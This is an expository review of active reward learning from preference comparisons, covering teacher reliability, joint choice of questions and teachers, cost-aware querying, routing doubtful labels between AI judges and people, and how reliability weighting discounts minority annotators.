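A system can pick the best of several finished answers by knowing only their correct order, but it needs to know the sizes of rewards to weigh gains against losses. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) describes an action with equal chances of winning some reward and losing 10. Taking this gamble is better than getting nothing only if the prize exceeds 10. An error-free teacher who compares outcomes will prefer the prize to nothing, and nothing to the loss, whether the prize is worth 1 or 100. Training a chatbot involves a similar calculation,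 since it aims for the highest average reward over many uncertain outputs.

Error-free answers can still reveal the relative sizes of the weights if the questions vary enough. Suppose a teacher who makes no errors would give up two points of a restaurant's cleanliness for three extra points of spiciness, but not for one. A point of spiciness must then be worth between two-thirds of a point and two points of cleanliness, and more questions would narrow the range. The teacher's answers can never reveal the overall scale of the weights, but doubling every weight leaves every recommendation unchanged. Barnett and colleagues measured the distance to the true weights, which includes errors of scale, so some of the advantage they found may not affect which restaurant the system recommends.

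Inferring the size of reward differences from a teacher's mistakes also requires an accurate β. Barnett and colleagues gave their learner the true values, but with real people it would have only rough estimates.

### Choosing the question as well

Barnett and colleagues drew their questions at random to isolate the effect of choosing teachers. Most research on choosing questions instead assumes a single teacher. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), for instance, leaves multiple annotators to future work. According to *Active Reward Modeling* (2025), good questions compare options with moderate differences in reward and cover the range of things the reward model has to score.

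The best type of question can also depend on who answers it. Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons are more informative than demonstrations when people act very badly, even if β is the same for both types of feedback.

In their work on dual active learning, Liu and colleagues choose the question and the teacher together. The reward is again a weighted sum of features, with unknown weights θ, and z is the difference in features between the two options. One answer contributes

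$$\beta^2\,\mu(1-\mu)\,zz^\top$$

to the information matrix H, which records how much the answers so far reveal about each weight and each combination of weights. The first part of the expression is the information about the gap, and z determines which weights the answer helps to measure.

The weights that remain plausible form an ellipsoid around the current estimate. As the determinant of H grows, the ellipsoid's volume shrinks. Statisticians call a set of measurements D-optimal if it makes this determinant as large as possible. One more answer multiplies the determinant by 1 plus a score:

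$$\text{score} = \beta^2\,\mu(1-\mu)\; z^\top H^{-1} z$$

The last factor is large when z involves weights that the learner knows little about. The method then works as follows:

1. Collect some answers to varied questions from several teachers, and estimate θ.
2. Use this estimate to predict μ for every pairing of a question with a teacher, and calculate each pairing's score.
3. Put the highest-scoring question to its teacher.
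4. Estimate θ again with the new answer included, and return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

Take a reward with two features and estimated weights of 1 and 0.2. The learner already has 100 units of information about the first weight but only 4 about the second, and it can ask a teacher with β = 1 or one with β = 4. These are the scores for three possible questions:

| Difference in the two features | Estimated gap | Score with β = 1 | Score with β = 4 |
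|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| 0 and 10 | 2 | 2.62 | 0.13 |
| 0 and 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.37 | 2.62 |

The question about the first feature is nearly worthless because the learner already knows that weight well. When the second feature differs by 10, the less reliable teacher is the better choice, as Barnett and colleagues would predict. But asking the more reliable teacher a question where that feature differs by 2.5 gives exactly the same score, because β and z enter the score only through their product. A teacher with four times the β therefore provides the same information on a question with a quarter of the difference.

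The less rational teacher's advantage therefore depends on the question being fixed. A learner that can choose its questions can ask the best teacher to compare a more closely matched pair, and it needs the weaker teacher only when it has no suitable close pair. Close pairs may be scarce in practice, and real experts may find subtle differences harder to judge than the formula predicts.

Liu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed question, the most rational teacher isn't always the most informative. They conclude that developers should not rely only on lawyers to judge legal answers, because people from other fields can offer valuable insights. The theorem doesn't support this conclusion. Everyone in their model shares the same reward, so someone who knows less law differs from a lawyer only in having a higher error rate. There may be good reasons outside the model to consult non-lawyers.

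A second, more useful theorem is that, as the number of answers grows, the uncertainty in θ approaches the smallest volume that any way of choosing questions and teachers could achieve. In the limit, choosing both is therefore at least as good as choosing only questions or only teachers. The proof assumes known β's and a fixed set of features. For a reward model whose features change during training, the score is only a local approximation, and Liu and colleagues note in their survey that researchers have not fully studied how good such approximations are.

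### Results with simulated teachers

Liu and colleagues tested the method on a reward with five weights. They simulated 20 teachers, gave each a separate β between 0 and 2 for each of five topics, and let the learner buy 1,000 answers from a pool of 10,000 questions. They measured the average distance between the estimated weights and the true ones:

| What the learner chooses | Average error |
|---|---|
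| Questions and teachers | 1.25 |
| Questions only | 1.48 |
| Teachers only | 2.16 |
| Neither (both random) | 3.30 |

Choosing questions helped much more than choosing teachers, and a learner that chose only questions got most of the benefit of choosing both. The question pool was large and varied, while the best teacher on a topic was only about twice as good as the average one. An older method that chooses questions but omits the factor μ(1−μ) from its score had an error of 1.84. Omitting this factor would hurt teacher selection even more, because the score would then always be highest for the teacher with the largest β.

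Recalculating the scores after every answer took about 1,000 seconds per run. Choosing 50 pairings at a time reduced this to 28 seconds and raised the error only slightly, to 1.29. At that batch size, choosing only the questions gave an error of 1.34, so also choosing the teachers made very little difference.

The errors are large because the questions were very hard. The vector of five true weights has length 1.12, so a learner that guessed zero for every weight would have had a smaller error than any of these methods, though it couldn't have ranked anything. The published settings imply an average reward gap of about 0.27 between the two options in a pair, and at that gap even a teacher with β = 2 is right only 63% of the time.

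This also means that the simulation hardly tests the less-rational-teacher result. At a gap of 0.27, the most informative β would be about 9, far above that of any available teacher, so the learner should nearly always ask the teacher with the highest β for the topic. On questions this close, information is roughly proportional to β², so the best of 20 teachers would provide about 2.7 times as much as a random one. That should reduce the error by about 39%, which is consistent with the 34% reduction from choosing only teachers. A learner that always asked the most rational teacher would probably have done about as well, but Liu and colleagues did not include one.

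They also varied the range of β values and found that the system made better decisions when the maximum was 3 than when it was 1 or 2. They attribute this to the wider choice of teachers. But a higher maximum also makes the average teacher more reliable, so random selection should have improved too.

### Results with recorded answers

For a test on real answers, Liu and colleagues used 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, with people sorted into 14 groups and questions into 22 topics as before. A 7-billion-parameter language model, Gemma, turned each answer into 3,072 features. The learner could use 5,000 comparisons to fit the reward weights. It then picked its favourite among the two to four answers that people had rated for each question, and Liu and colleagues averaged the human ratings of its picks, on a scale of 100:

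| What the learner chooses | Batches of 50 | Batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and teachers | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Teachers only | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Questions only | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| Neither (both random) | 68.7 | 69.3 |

Choosing both the teacher and the question was again the best policy, but choosing only the teacher now did better than choosing only the question, which did worse than choosing at random. One possible reason is that the score relies on the model's features. With 3,072 features, the pairs that look most informative may just be unusual ones, such as those with garbled answers, that provide little information about ordinary conversations.

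There may also be little to explain. Random selection doesn't depend on the batch size, so its two results should differ only by chance, yet they differ by 0.57 points. The joint method's lead over random selection was 1.03 points with batches of 50 and 0.51 with batches of 100. Liu and colleagues report p-values of 0.003 or less for these leads, which is hard to reconcile with a 0.57-point difference between two results from the same random procedure. With batches of 100, random selection also beat choosing only teachers.

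The results on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which the better answer is known, are more convincing. With batches of 50, the joint method picked the better answer in 90.6% of the easy pairs from AlpacaEval, compared with 79.0% for random selection. On pairs of computer programs in six languages, it beat random selection by 2 to 5 points, but its accuracy was between 56% and 63%, and guessing would give 50%. Choosing only teachers or only questions did not consistently improve on random selection for the programs.

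The PRISM experiment provides less clear evidence about asking people. Each comparison has only one person's answer, so nobody knows what a member of another group would have said about the same pair. Liu and colleagues also estimated the β's from recorded answers before selection began, and the budget of 5,000 doesn't include those answers. A group's high β may again reflect common tastes instead of good judgement.

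In another experiment, three language models served as teachers for two other public datasets, and the joint method again predicted the preferred answers best. To fix the scale, Liu and colleagues required each model's β's to sum to 10 across five topics. This constraint assumes that all three models are equally reliable on average, so the learner could only exploit differences in which topics each model was good at.

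Their robustness test, in which the learner chose teachers using inflated β's, is also easier to pass than it looks. Even with added errors as large as 3 on true values of at most 2, the teacher who appeared best out of 20 would have had a true β of about 1.7 on average, compared with 1.9 for the best teacher. The difference is small, so it isn't surprising that performance held up.

They only raised the β's, but setting one too low may do more harm in teacher selection. A learner that overrates a teacher will ask them often and, if it keeps updating its estimates, will discover the mistake from their answers. If it underrates an excellent teacher, it may stop asking them and so get no answers that could correct its estimate.

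## Deciding when an answer is worth its cost

The selection methods in the previous section assume that every answer costs the same and give the learner a fixed number of them. In practice, costs differ greatly, and at some point a learner should stop asking and act on what it knows. Freedman and colleagues' model, the Hidden Utility Bandit, accounts for both the differing costs and the decision about when to stop asking.

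Teacher selection is an older problem in classification, although the Hidden Utility Bandit paper describes it as new. *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* (2026) cites papers from 2008 and 2010 on buying labels from several imperfect labellers at different prices. The Hidden Utility Bandit differs in that the learner has to earn reward while it is still learning what the reward is.

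### Rewards the learner cannot see

In an ordinary multi-armed bandit, a learner repeatedly chooses among options, called arms after the levers of slot machines, and sees how much each choice pays. The Hidden Utility Bandit hides the payment. It has three main parts:

- items, each with a utility that the learner doesn't know;
- arms, each of which produces the items in fixed proportions that the learner doesn't know either;
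- teachers, who share one utility function and each have a known β and a known price.

At each step the learner either pulls an arm or asks a teacher. If it pulls an arm, it receives an item and that item's utility, but sees only the item. If it asks a teacher, it pays the price and hears which of two randomly drawn items the teacher prefers. It tries to maximise total utility minus prices, with later steps counting for less.

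Asking also uses a step, so the full cost of a question is the teacher's price plus the utility the learner would have earned by pulling an arm instead.

In Freedman and colleagues' main example, a system recommends conferences to a PhD student. The items are three types of paper: applications (utility 8), benchmarks (5) and theory (1). The arms are three conferences. ICLR produces 80% applications and 20% theory, for an average utility of 6.6. ICML produces 20% applications and 80% benchmarks, averaging 5.6, and AAAI averages 3.2. The teachers are three professors with β's of 0, 0.01 and 50. They charge nothing, so the only loss from asking a question is a day without a recommendation.

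### Planning several steps ahead

Their algorithm, Active Teacher Selection (ATS), first rewrites the bandit as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions in which part of the situation is hidden. Here, the true utilities and the arms' proportions are hidden. They never change, so an action can affect only the learner's reward and its beliefs about these hidden values.

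Finding the best plan exactly is usually infeasible, so ATS searches by simulation:

1. Draw one possible world from the current belief.
2. Simulate a few actions in it, such as asking a professor and then recommending a conference, together with the answers and papers that might result.
3. Work out which arm looks best after those results, and estimate the remaining reward by assuming that the learner pulls this arm from then on.
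4. Repeat many times, take the action with the highest average total, and update the belief with the real result.

Suppose the learner knows everything in the conference example except whether applications are worth 8 or 6, which it considers equally likely. If they are worth 8, ICLR is worth 6.6 and ICML 5.6. If they are worth 6, ICLR is worth 5.0 and ICML 5.2. Without more information, the learner should recommend ICLR, which averages 5.8. If it knew the answer, it could switch to ICML when applications are worth 6, and would average 5.9.

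That is a gain of 0.1 a day. Freedman and colleagues weight each day at 99% of the one before, so all the days from tomorrow onwards are together worth 99 times as much as today, and the gain adds up to 9.9. Giving up today's recommendation loses 5.8. The learner should therefore ask if one answer would settle the matter, but not if it would take two. Barnett and colleagues' method, which plans only one answer ahead and is designed only to learn the reward, cannot make this comparison.

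As the number of simulations grows, ATS's choice approaches the best possible one, but there is no guarantee for a realistic number. A search of limited depth may also undervalue weak teachers. If it takes twenty answers to change the recommendation, a search three steps deep will find no benefit in the first.

### The paper-recommendation test

Freedman and colleagues created 20 versions of the conference problem with different utilities and proportions, and ran each algorithm 25 times per version, for 1,000 steps each time. The baselines were random learners and three "naive" learners, which explored for 50, 100 or 200 steps, estimated the utilities once, and then always recommended the conference that looked best. ATS earned the most reward and ended with the most accurate utilities. The naive learners with the two longer exploration periods found the best conference about as often as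 ATS, but earned less because they had spent more time exploring.

The comparison puts the naive learners at a large disadvantage, because they infer the utilities from the professor with β = 0.01. On the widest gap in the example, 7 units, that professor answers correctly about 52% of the time. One answer provides β²μ(1−μ) = 0.000025 units of information about a gap, so measuring a gap with a standard error of one unit takes about 40,000 answers. A naive learner that explores for 200 steps gets about 33 answers on each pair, which gives a standard error of about 35 units.

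These learners could not have used the other professors, because the naive formula divides by β, which rules out a β of 0, and takes the logarithm of the odds of an error, which is infinite for a professor who never makes one. Surprisingly, they still recommended the best conference about twice as often as a learner recommending at random. The best conference was first on the list in every problem, so it would have helped if they broke ties in favour of the first. Alternatively, the published description of the baseline may be incomplete.

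A fairer baseline would have asked the professor with β = 50 until it had an answer for all three pairs of paper types. With randomly drawn pairs, this takes five or six questions on average and reveals the complete order of the utilities. ATS could do the same, so the test mainly shows that asking an excellent teacher is better than asking a useless one.

The test also can't show the benefit of noisy teachers, whose mistakes can reveal how much better one option is than another. Freedman and colleagues explain why a noisier professor may be more informative with an example in which applications are worth either 8 or 6, but none of their three professors could tell these values apart. Asked to compare applications with benchmarks, the professor with β = 50 would pick applications in either case. The one with β = 0.01 would pick them 50.7% of the time if they are worth 8 and 50.2% if they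 are worth 6. About 20 answers from a professor with β = 1 would usually be enough to distinguish the two cases, but the experiment has no such professor.

In a second comparison, ATS decided when to ask, but a professor picked at random answered. It then recommended all the conferences about equally often. Freedman and colleagues conclude that choosing the teacher matters, which is surely right when two of the three professors are practically guessing. But a professor picked at random still gets the order right two times in three, so about a hundred answers should reveal the order of the three paper types. They don't specify what reliability this version assumed for the random professor, and if it was too high, a single wrong answer could have ruled out the true order.

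They also tried charging ATS 1, 2 and 3 units to ask the three professors, and multiplied these prices by different factors. As prices rose, ATS asked less often, took longer to find the best conference and earned slightly less.

The paper's formulas for how many questions a learner needs are best ignored. The proof of the lower bound divides by a negative logarithm without reversing the inequality, and the upper bound falls, when it should rise, as the required confidence increases.

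### The vaccine test

The second experiment treats medical tests as teachers. The arms are vaccine A, vaccine B and no vaccine, and the items are a patient's symptoms: none (utility 8), a cough (3) or a fever (0.5). Vaccine A is worth 7.5 on average, vaccine B 5.75 and no vaccine 5.0. Freedman and colleagues set the β's with the estimator described earlier and based the prices on American costs:

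| Teacher | β | Price in dollars | Price in units of utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom survey | 0.36 | 1.20 | 0.006 |
| Antigen test | 1.32 | 42 | 0.21 |
| PCR test | 2.54 | 62 | 0.31 |

ATS identified vaccine A with few tests. The naive learners also identified it but used far more tests. A learner that picked arms at random and never tested earned slightly more reward than ATS but never found out which vaccine was best.

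Freedman and colleagues suggest that the random learner did better because it avoided the high cost of testing. The prices seem too low to explain this. Choosing arms at random earns 6.1 per step, so a step spent on testing forgoes about 20 times the price of a PCR test. A learner that gave vaccine A at all its remaining steps could spend about 18% of its steps on PCR tests before falling behind the random learner. ATS probably lost more by using steps for testing and trying the other arms than by paying for the tests.

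The result also exposes a mismatch between the goal of Freedman and colleagues, who want the trial to find the best vaccine, and the algorithm's objective, which counts only the discounted benefit to patients during the trial. At a discount factor of 0.99, half of the weight falls on the first 69 steps. If the winning vaccine will later go to millions of people, the objective should include them, and a good deal of early testing is then worthwhile.

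Freedman and colleagues' numbers need checking before anyone uses them. They say they multiplied the dollar prices by 0.05, but the prices in their table match a factor of 0.005. The β's correspond to plausible accuracies for these tests (59%, 79% and 93%) if the gap in utility between a healthy and an infected patient is 1. But in the table of utilities, the gap between no symptoms and a fever is 7.5. If the simulation used that gap, the cheap survey was right 94% of the time and the PCR test almost never erred, so the expensive tests could improve little on the survey.

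### What a budget buys

Most developers face a simpler version of the problem, which is how to spend a fixed sum of money on answers from specialists, crowdworkers or AI judges (language models asked to compare options). If two people differ only in β and price, the learner can compare them by how much information their answers provide per dollar. Suppose a crowdworker with β = 0.5 charges $1.30 per comparison and a specialist has β = 4. When two options are almost equal, information is proportional to β², so the specialist's answer is worth 64 times as much, or $83. It is worth $35 when the gap between the options is 0.5, and only about $6 when the gap is 1. Specialists should therefore get the close comparisons, but even there they may be too expensive if they need over an hour for each one, as the experts in *GDPval* did.

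This calculation doesn't work for AI judges, because their errors are often systematic. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people compared 30 pairs of answers that differed in style, and they preferred the version with markdown formatting 57% of the time. Four of five AI judges preferred it 17 to 40 percentage points more often than the two people did. Asking one of those judges again would only repeat the preference.

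*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a human comparison costs $1.30, based on an earlier project's payments to crowdworkers. A synthetic comparison, in which one language model writes the conversation and another judges the answers, costs an estimated $0.0102. Nearly all of that went to asking the judge about each pair 32 times. On average, 92% of the judge's votes agreed with its majority, so a single vote would usually have given the same label for about a twentieth of the price.

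Suppose a developer has $2,000 and 10,000 pairs to label. An AI judge can label all of them for $102 and gets 78% right. The remaining $1,898 can buy 1,460 answers from crowdworkers, who are right 83% of the time, or 37 answers from specialists, who charge $50 and are right 95% of the time. Suppose also that the developer can identify a group of doubtful pairs on which the AI judge is right only half the time. The accuracies and the specialists' price are assumptions, and human answers replace the judge's:

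| Plan | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| Crowdworkers only, one answer each on 1,538 pairs | 1,277 |
| AI judge only | 7,800 |
| AI judge, then crowdworkers on random pairs | 7,873 |
| AI judge, then crowdworkers on doubtful pairs | 8,282 |
| AI judge, then specialists on doubtful pairs | 7,817 |

Choosing the right pairs makes the crowdworkers' labels more than six times as valuable. The crowdworkers would probably be less accurate on doubtful pairs too, but even at 65% accuracy they would add 219 correct labels. The specialists are better value only if crowdworkers do barely better than chance on those pairs, for example because the answers being compared contain errors that only a specialist would notice.

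Banerjee and colleagues tested how such budgets affect a finished model. They trained three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on human or synthetic data and had another AI judge the models' answers against reference answers. With synthetic data, most of the improvement came within the first few hundred dollars. On general helpfulness, the best human dataset barely improved the models at budgets up to $1,000, but at $13,000 it beat the best synthetic result for two of the three models. On summarisation, human data never matched synthetic data.

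The experiment compares the writers of the answers as well as the judges, so it is weaker evidence about judges than it looks. The human and synthetic datasets contain different answers, and training begins by imitating the preferred ones. The synthetic answers came from a model already trained as an assistant.

Mixing the two sources did not help either. With $13,000 to spend on summarisation data for Llama 3.1, mixtures won 52% to 56% of comparisons, against 59% for human data alone and 72% for the best synthetic run. But Banerjee and colleagues did not direct the human answers at the synthetic data's likely mistakes, and leave that for future work. In the budget example, that targeting produces most of the benefit.

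### Sending doubtful comparisons to a better judge

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, use a reward model to look for those mistakes. GPT-4o labels every pair, and they train the reward model on its labels. A label is suspect if the reward model scores the answer GPT-4o rejected higher than the other, or scores the two almost equally. People relabel some of the suspect pairs, and the next reward model trains on their labels, each repeated four times, together with the AI labels that look safe. Then the process repeats.

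On a dataset about helpful and harmless answers, this raised the reward model's accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6% with human labels for 6% of the pairs. On summaries, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels for 7% of the pairs. At $1.30 per pair, labelling 6% of the first dataset's 161,000 pairs would cost about $12,600, compared with $209,000 for all of them. Chat models trained on the resulting labels did slightly better than models trained on human labels for every pair.

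However, no new people took part. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on the original human answers and reversed every answer that differed from the model's prediction, which was 25% of them in the first dataset and 20% in the second. They then used the revised answers both as the people's responses and as the standard for measuring accuracy. Real people would contradict that standard on a fifth to a quarter of all pairs, and probably more often on the difficult pairs that the method selects. The savings may be real, but the accuracy figures are weak evidence of how often the method would agree with actual people.

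Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, apply the same idea one level down, with a fast reward model as the cheap judge and DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, as the expensive one. Their uncertainty score measures how far a pair lies from the reward model's training data. It deliberately leaves out cases where the model has seen plenty of similar pairs and predicts an even split, because a better judge can't resolve a real tie. These are the results on RewardBench:

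| Share of pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Most uncertain pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| All | 92.3% | 92.3% |

Counting calls makes the method look slightly more efficient than it is, because DeepSeek-R1 takes longer on uncertain pairs. But sending the most uncertain 24.1% of pairs was still more accurate than sending a random 42.5%, which took the same 540 seconds. When Xu and colleagues used the router to train a chat model, the gains were small. The model's win rate on Arena-Hard was 29.8% with about 18% of pairs routed by uncertainty, 28.5% with about as many routed at random, and 28.1% with none routed. They suggest sending the most uncertain pairs to people as a next step, but haven't tested it.

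In October 2026, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, tried a way of splitting the work when people want different things. A small language model predicts each person's choices, and three stronger models estimate where it is wrong. If p is the small model's probability that the person prefers the first answer, and m is the stronger models' average, the expected squared error is

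$$m(1-p)^2 + (1-m)p^2$$

The method collects true labels where this error is large, and gives extra weight to people whom the small model predicts badly or whom the developer wants to prioritise. With true labels for 20% of the comparisons, it achieved 75% to 86% of the improvement from labelling all of them, compared with 50% to 59% for the best existing method tested.

The experiment used fictional profiles with synthetic preferences instead of real people, so it shows that the method can find a small model's errors, but not that it can learn what real people want. The method also has a hidden cost, because three stronger models must first judge every comparison. A developer who already has those judgments could use them directly as labels, which would leave fewer errors for people to correct.

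### When another opinion adds little

All these routers depend on a good measure of doubt. In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, Lail (2026) found that the most obvious measure, the judge's own confidence, was useless. An AI judge had to predict how often each side of a loaded three-sided die would come up. Its average confidence was 91 out of 100 when it knew nothing about the die and 0.4 when it had a vague hint, but its errors were about equally large in both cases.

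The training data can also affect how confident a classifier is when it is wrong. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), researchers trained four hate-speech classifiers on 25,000 AI labels that cost $29. Three of them did better than classifiers trained on $316 worth of human labels. But 11% to 39% of the AI-label classifiers' errors had a confidence above 90%, compared with up to 14% for those trained on human labels. Sending only low-confidence cases to people would therefore miss more of the errors made by classifiers trained on AI labels.

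When the judge predicts an even split, it may have little information about what people think, or it may have evidence that they disagree. Lail separates the two cases by treating the judge's prediction as a number of imaginary answers. Suppose a prediction of 50% counts as five answers, split evenly. If nobody has answered yet, one real answer moves the estimate to 3.5/6, or 58%. If ten people have already split five to five, one more answer moves it to 8.5/16, or 53%. Both estimates start at 50%, but another answer is more valuable in the first case because it changes the estimate more.

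Lail tested this on 3,113 pairs of sentences, each with labels from 100 people. Sending people the 10% of items with the most uncertainty from the judge's lack of knowledge removed 15.0 units of error, while sending those with the most total uncertainty removed 8.2. But choosing the items with the fewest labels removed 14.3, so developers can get nearly all of this benefit by counting labels.

The value of another judge also depends on which judges the learner has already asked. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, use a small set of labelled examples to measure how much each AI judge would improve the current panel. They add the most useful judge, call some judges only for certain kinds of question, and stop when the next one would reduce the squared error by less than 0.005. On a test of whether judges can tell which answer follows instructions, the method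 reached 73% accuracy with about 3.5 calls per question, compared with 67% for an unweighted panel of all seven judges. On votes from Chatbot Arena, it stopped after one judge. Calling every judge and learning how to combine their answers usually gave the smallest error, but at two to seven times the cost.

### From three conferences to a language model

These routers decide where to send a comparison, but they don't plan ahead as ATS does. ATS needs a belief over every possible reward. Three items with ten possible utilities each give 1,000 combinations. The reward that Liu and colleagues fitted to PRISM has 3,072 weights, so ten values per weight would give 10^3072. Freedman and colleagues suggest approximating the belief, for example with an ensemble, a set of reward models whose disagreement indicates uncertainty.

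Disagreement between reward models can be misleading, though. One model may score two answers 1 and 3 while another scores them 11 and 13. Both predict the same choice with the same probability, because comparisons reveal only differences between answers to the same prompt. Xu and colleagues therefore use a model that scores pairs in their work on uncertain reward models. Methods designed for one consistent teacher can also fail with a crowd. When *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* replaced simulated answers with crowdsourced ones, actively choosing questions did much worse than choosing them at random on two of its control tasks.

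A planner must also predict what the system will do with an answer. In the conference problem, the system simply recommends a different conference, but a chatbot's developer would have to predict how retraining on the answer would change the model's behaviour, and simulate this thousands of times before each question. *Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (2025) avoids this problem by not looking ahead. Its method samples a quality value for each of several reward models from its current belief, uses the model with the highest value to label a pair, and then updates the belief. The paper leaves the cost of running the reward models to future work.

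Finally, ATS waits for each answer before choosing the next action. But people on an annotation platform answer in large batches that may take days, so a developer has to commit most of the budget before seeing the first answers.

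## How reliability weighting discounts people who want something different

Suppose that 80 people share one view of what makes a good answer and 20 people share another. Each person answers every question, makes a mistake on 5% of them, and otherwise reports the answer they want. The two groups want different answers on 30% of the questions.

On a contested question, the majority's view gets 77 votes on average: 76 from the majority and one from a minority member who slipped. A learner without an answer key takes that view as the right answer, so it scores majority members as 95% accurate. A minority member matches the consensus on 95% of the agreed questions but only 5% of the contested ones. Their apparent accuracy is

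$$0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.05 = 0.68$$

Under the log-odds rule, a minority member gets a weight of 0.75 and a majority member gets 2.94. The minority makes up 20% of the people but has 6% of the total weight on every question, including those on which the groups agree.

| Share of questions on which the groups differ | Minority member's apparent accuracy | Minority member's weight | Minority's share of total weight |
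|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 2.94 | 20% |
| 10% | 86% | 1.82 | 13% |
| 30% | 68% | 0.75 | 6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| 60% | 41% | −0.36 | negative |

If the groups differ on 60% of questions, the learner treats a minority member's answer as evidence for the other option, even on questions where the groups agree. A minority member who always picked the option they preferred would score 40%, slightly worse than one who sometimes slipped, while someone clicking at random would score 50%.

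A much larger minority would also lose most of its influence. If the split were 55 to 45 and the groups differed on 30% of questions, the 45 people would end up with less than a fifth of the total weight.

Differing on 30% of questions is not an extreme assumption. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) trains reward models for minority cultures using only the comparisons on which a general reward model disagrees with the minority's answer, which leaves between a third and a half of them. Some of those disagreements must be slips or mistakes by the general model, so the true share of contested questions is probably lower.

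### What weighting adds to pooling

Equal weighting doesn't protect the minority either, since the majority already wins nearly every contested question by about 77 votes to 23. But the learner can still infer from those 23 votes that the question is contested. Reliability weighting hides much of that disagreement by raising the majority's share of the weighted vote to 90%.

This affects the size of the rewards. If people are Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, slipping 5% of the time implies a utility gap of 2.94. An improvement that everyone wants is then worth 2.94 to each person. One that only the majority wants is worth 2.94 to 80 people and −2.94 to 20, or 1.77 on average. These are the values that different methods would infer:

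| Method | Improvement everyone wants | Improvement only the majority wants |
|---|---|---|
| True average | 2.94 | 1.77 |
| Equal weights | 2.94 | 1.21 |
| Log-odds weights | 2.94 | 2.15 |
| β's and reward fitted together | 3.35 | 2.09 |

Suppose one answer has two improvements that everyone wants, and another has three that only the majority wants. The first answer is better on average, 5.9 to 5.3. It also ranks higher under equal weights, but under log-odds weights the second answer ranks higher, 6.5 to 5.9.

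Fitting the β's and the reward together does less damage here, because the learner can explain part of the disagreement by a smaller gap between the two answers' rewards. It ranks the answers correctly but still gives minority members only 0.38 times the majority's β. If the learner also chooses whom to ask, it will seldom ask minority members, because information on close comparisons is proportional to β², and a minority member's answer would appear to be only a seventh as informative as a majority member's.

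When each question has only a few answers, weighting also makes the minority's view win less often. With five answers from randomly chosen people, that view wins about 8% of contested questions under equal weights and about 2% under log-odds weights.

The learner can also lose good evidence on questions where the groups agree. Suppose three minority members answer such a question correctly and one majority member makes a mistake. The three have a combined weight of 2.26, less than the majority member's 2.94, so the learner favors the wrong answer at odds of about two to one. Since all four people are equally careful, the odds should be 361 to one in favor of the correct answer.

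### Existing methods on a simulated minority

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) tested existing methods in *NUTMEG* on a simulated crowd with the same 80/20 split. The simulation had 150 people and 500 questions, each with two possible answers. Every question received five answers, so each person answered about 17 questions on average. The researchers varied the average rate at which people answered at random, from 0% to 25%, and the share of questions on which the groups had opposite opinions, from none to all.

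The comparison covered five methods: a majority vote, Dawid and Skene's method, MACE, Learning from Crowds, and Bayesian Classifier Combination. As the share of contested questions rose, all five continued to recover the majority's opinions accurately but recovered fewer and fewer of the minority's.

Much of this result follows from arithmetic. A method that gives one answer per question can't be right for both groups when they want opposite things. If it always finds the majority's opinion and the groups differ on 40% of questions, it will be right for the minority on exactly 60%. Plain voting has the same problem. The experiment shows that estimating reliability doesn't fix this, but it doesn't show that the minority fares worse than under voting.

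MACE's estimates of how careful each person was had a correlation of 0.58 with the true values, compared with 0.81 for a model that allowed each group its own answers. Ivey and colleagues warn that developers who use older models such as MACE may mistake good annotators who disagree for poor ones.

The correlations were similar for majority and minority members, but this doesn't mean the methods treated both groups alike. The correlation within the minority measures only how well a method ranks minority members relative to each other. If the method subtracted 20 points from every minority member's score, the correlation would stay the same. Comparing the groups' average scores would be a better test.

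### Whether real groups get different scores

Differences between groups are smaller in real data than in the worked example. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) used Cohen's kappa to measure how well each person's answers agreed with the majority label. When people labelled whether texts expressed disgust, 27 of 82 had a kappa below 0.3. Agreement was similarly low for more than 450 of the 1,481 people in a sentiment task, who judged whether texts were positive or negative. A reliability score based on consensus would mark down about a third of the people in each dataset.

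In the sentiment data, average agreement was 0.42 for White annotators and 0.37 for Black annotators (p = 0.03). Agreement did not differ significantly by gender or politics. The racial gap is only about a fifth of the standard deviation within each group, so race does little to predict any one person's score. The evidence may be weaker than the p-value suggests, because the reported test implies about 2,390 observations from a dataset of 1,481 people and may have counted some of them more than once.

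An existing answer key can also favour one group. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) asked 262 Americans to rate how offensive 1,500 Reddit comments were, then compared the ratings with other people's existing scores for the same comments. The correlation was 0.66 for White participants' average ratings and about 0.4 for Black and Asian participants'. Pei and Jurgens infer that White people probably produced most of the original scores.

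The difference in correlations may arise because more ratings were averaged for one group than for the other. In a sample that mirrors the US population, each comment would get about six ratings from White participants and one from a Black participant, and averaging six ratings removes a lot of noise. Given how little the participants agreed with one another, a correlation of 0.66 for an average of six ratings would fall to about 0.42 for a single rating, even if the two groups had identical views.

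A separate analysis avoids this problem because it compared ratings of the same comments. On a five-point scale, Black participants rated the comments about 0.3 points more offensive than White participants did. This is better evidence of a real difference. If a developer used White participants' ratings as the answer key, Black participants would be scored as somewhat less reliable.

In their pilot study, Pei and Jurgens used MACE to score eight people on this task and removed one with a very low score. That person may have been clicking at random or may have had an unusual sense of what is offensive.

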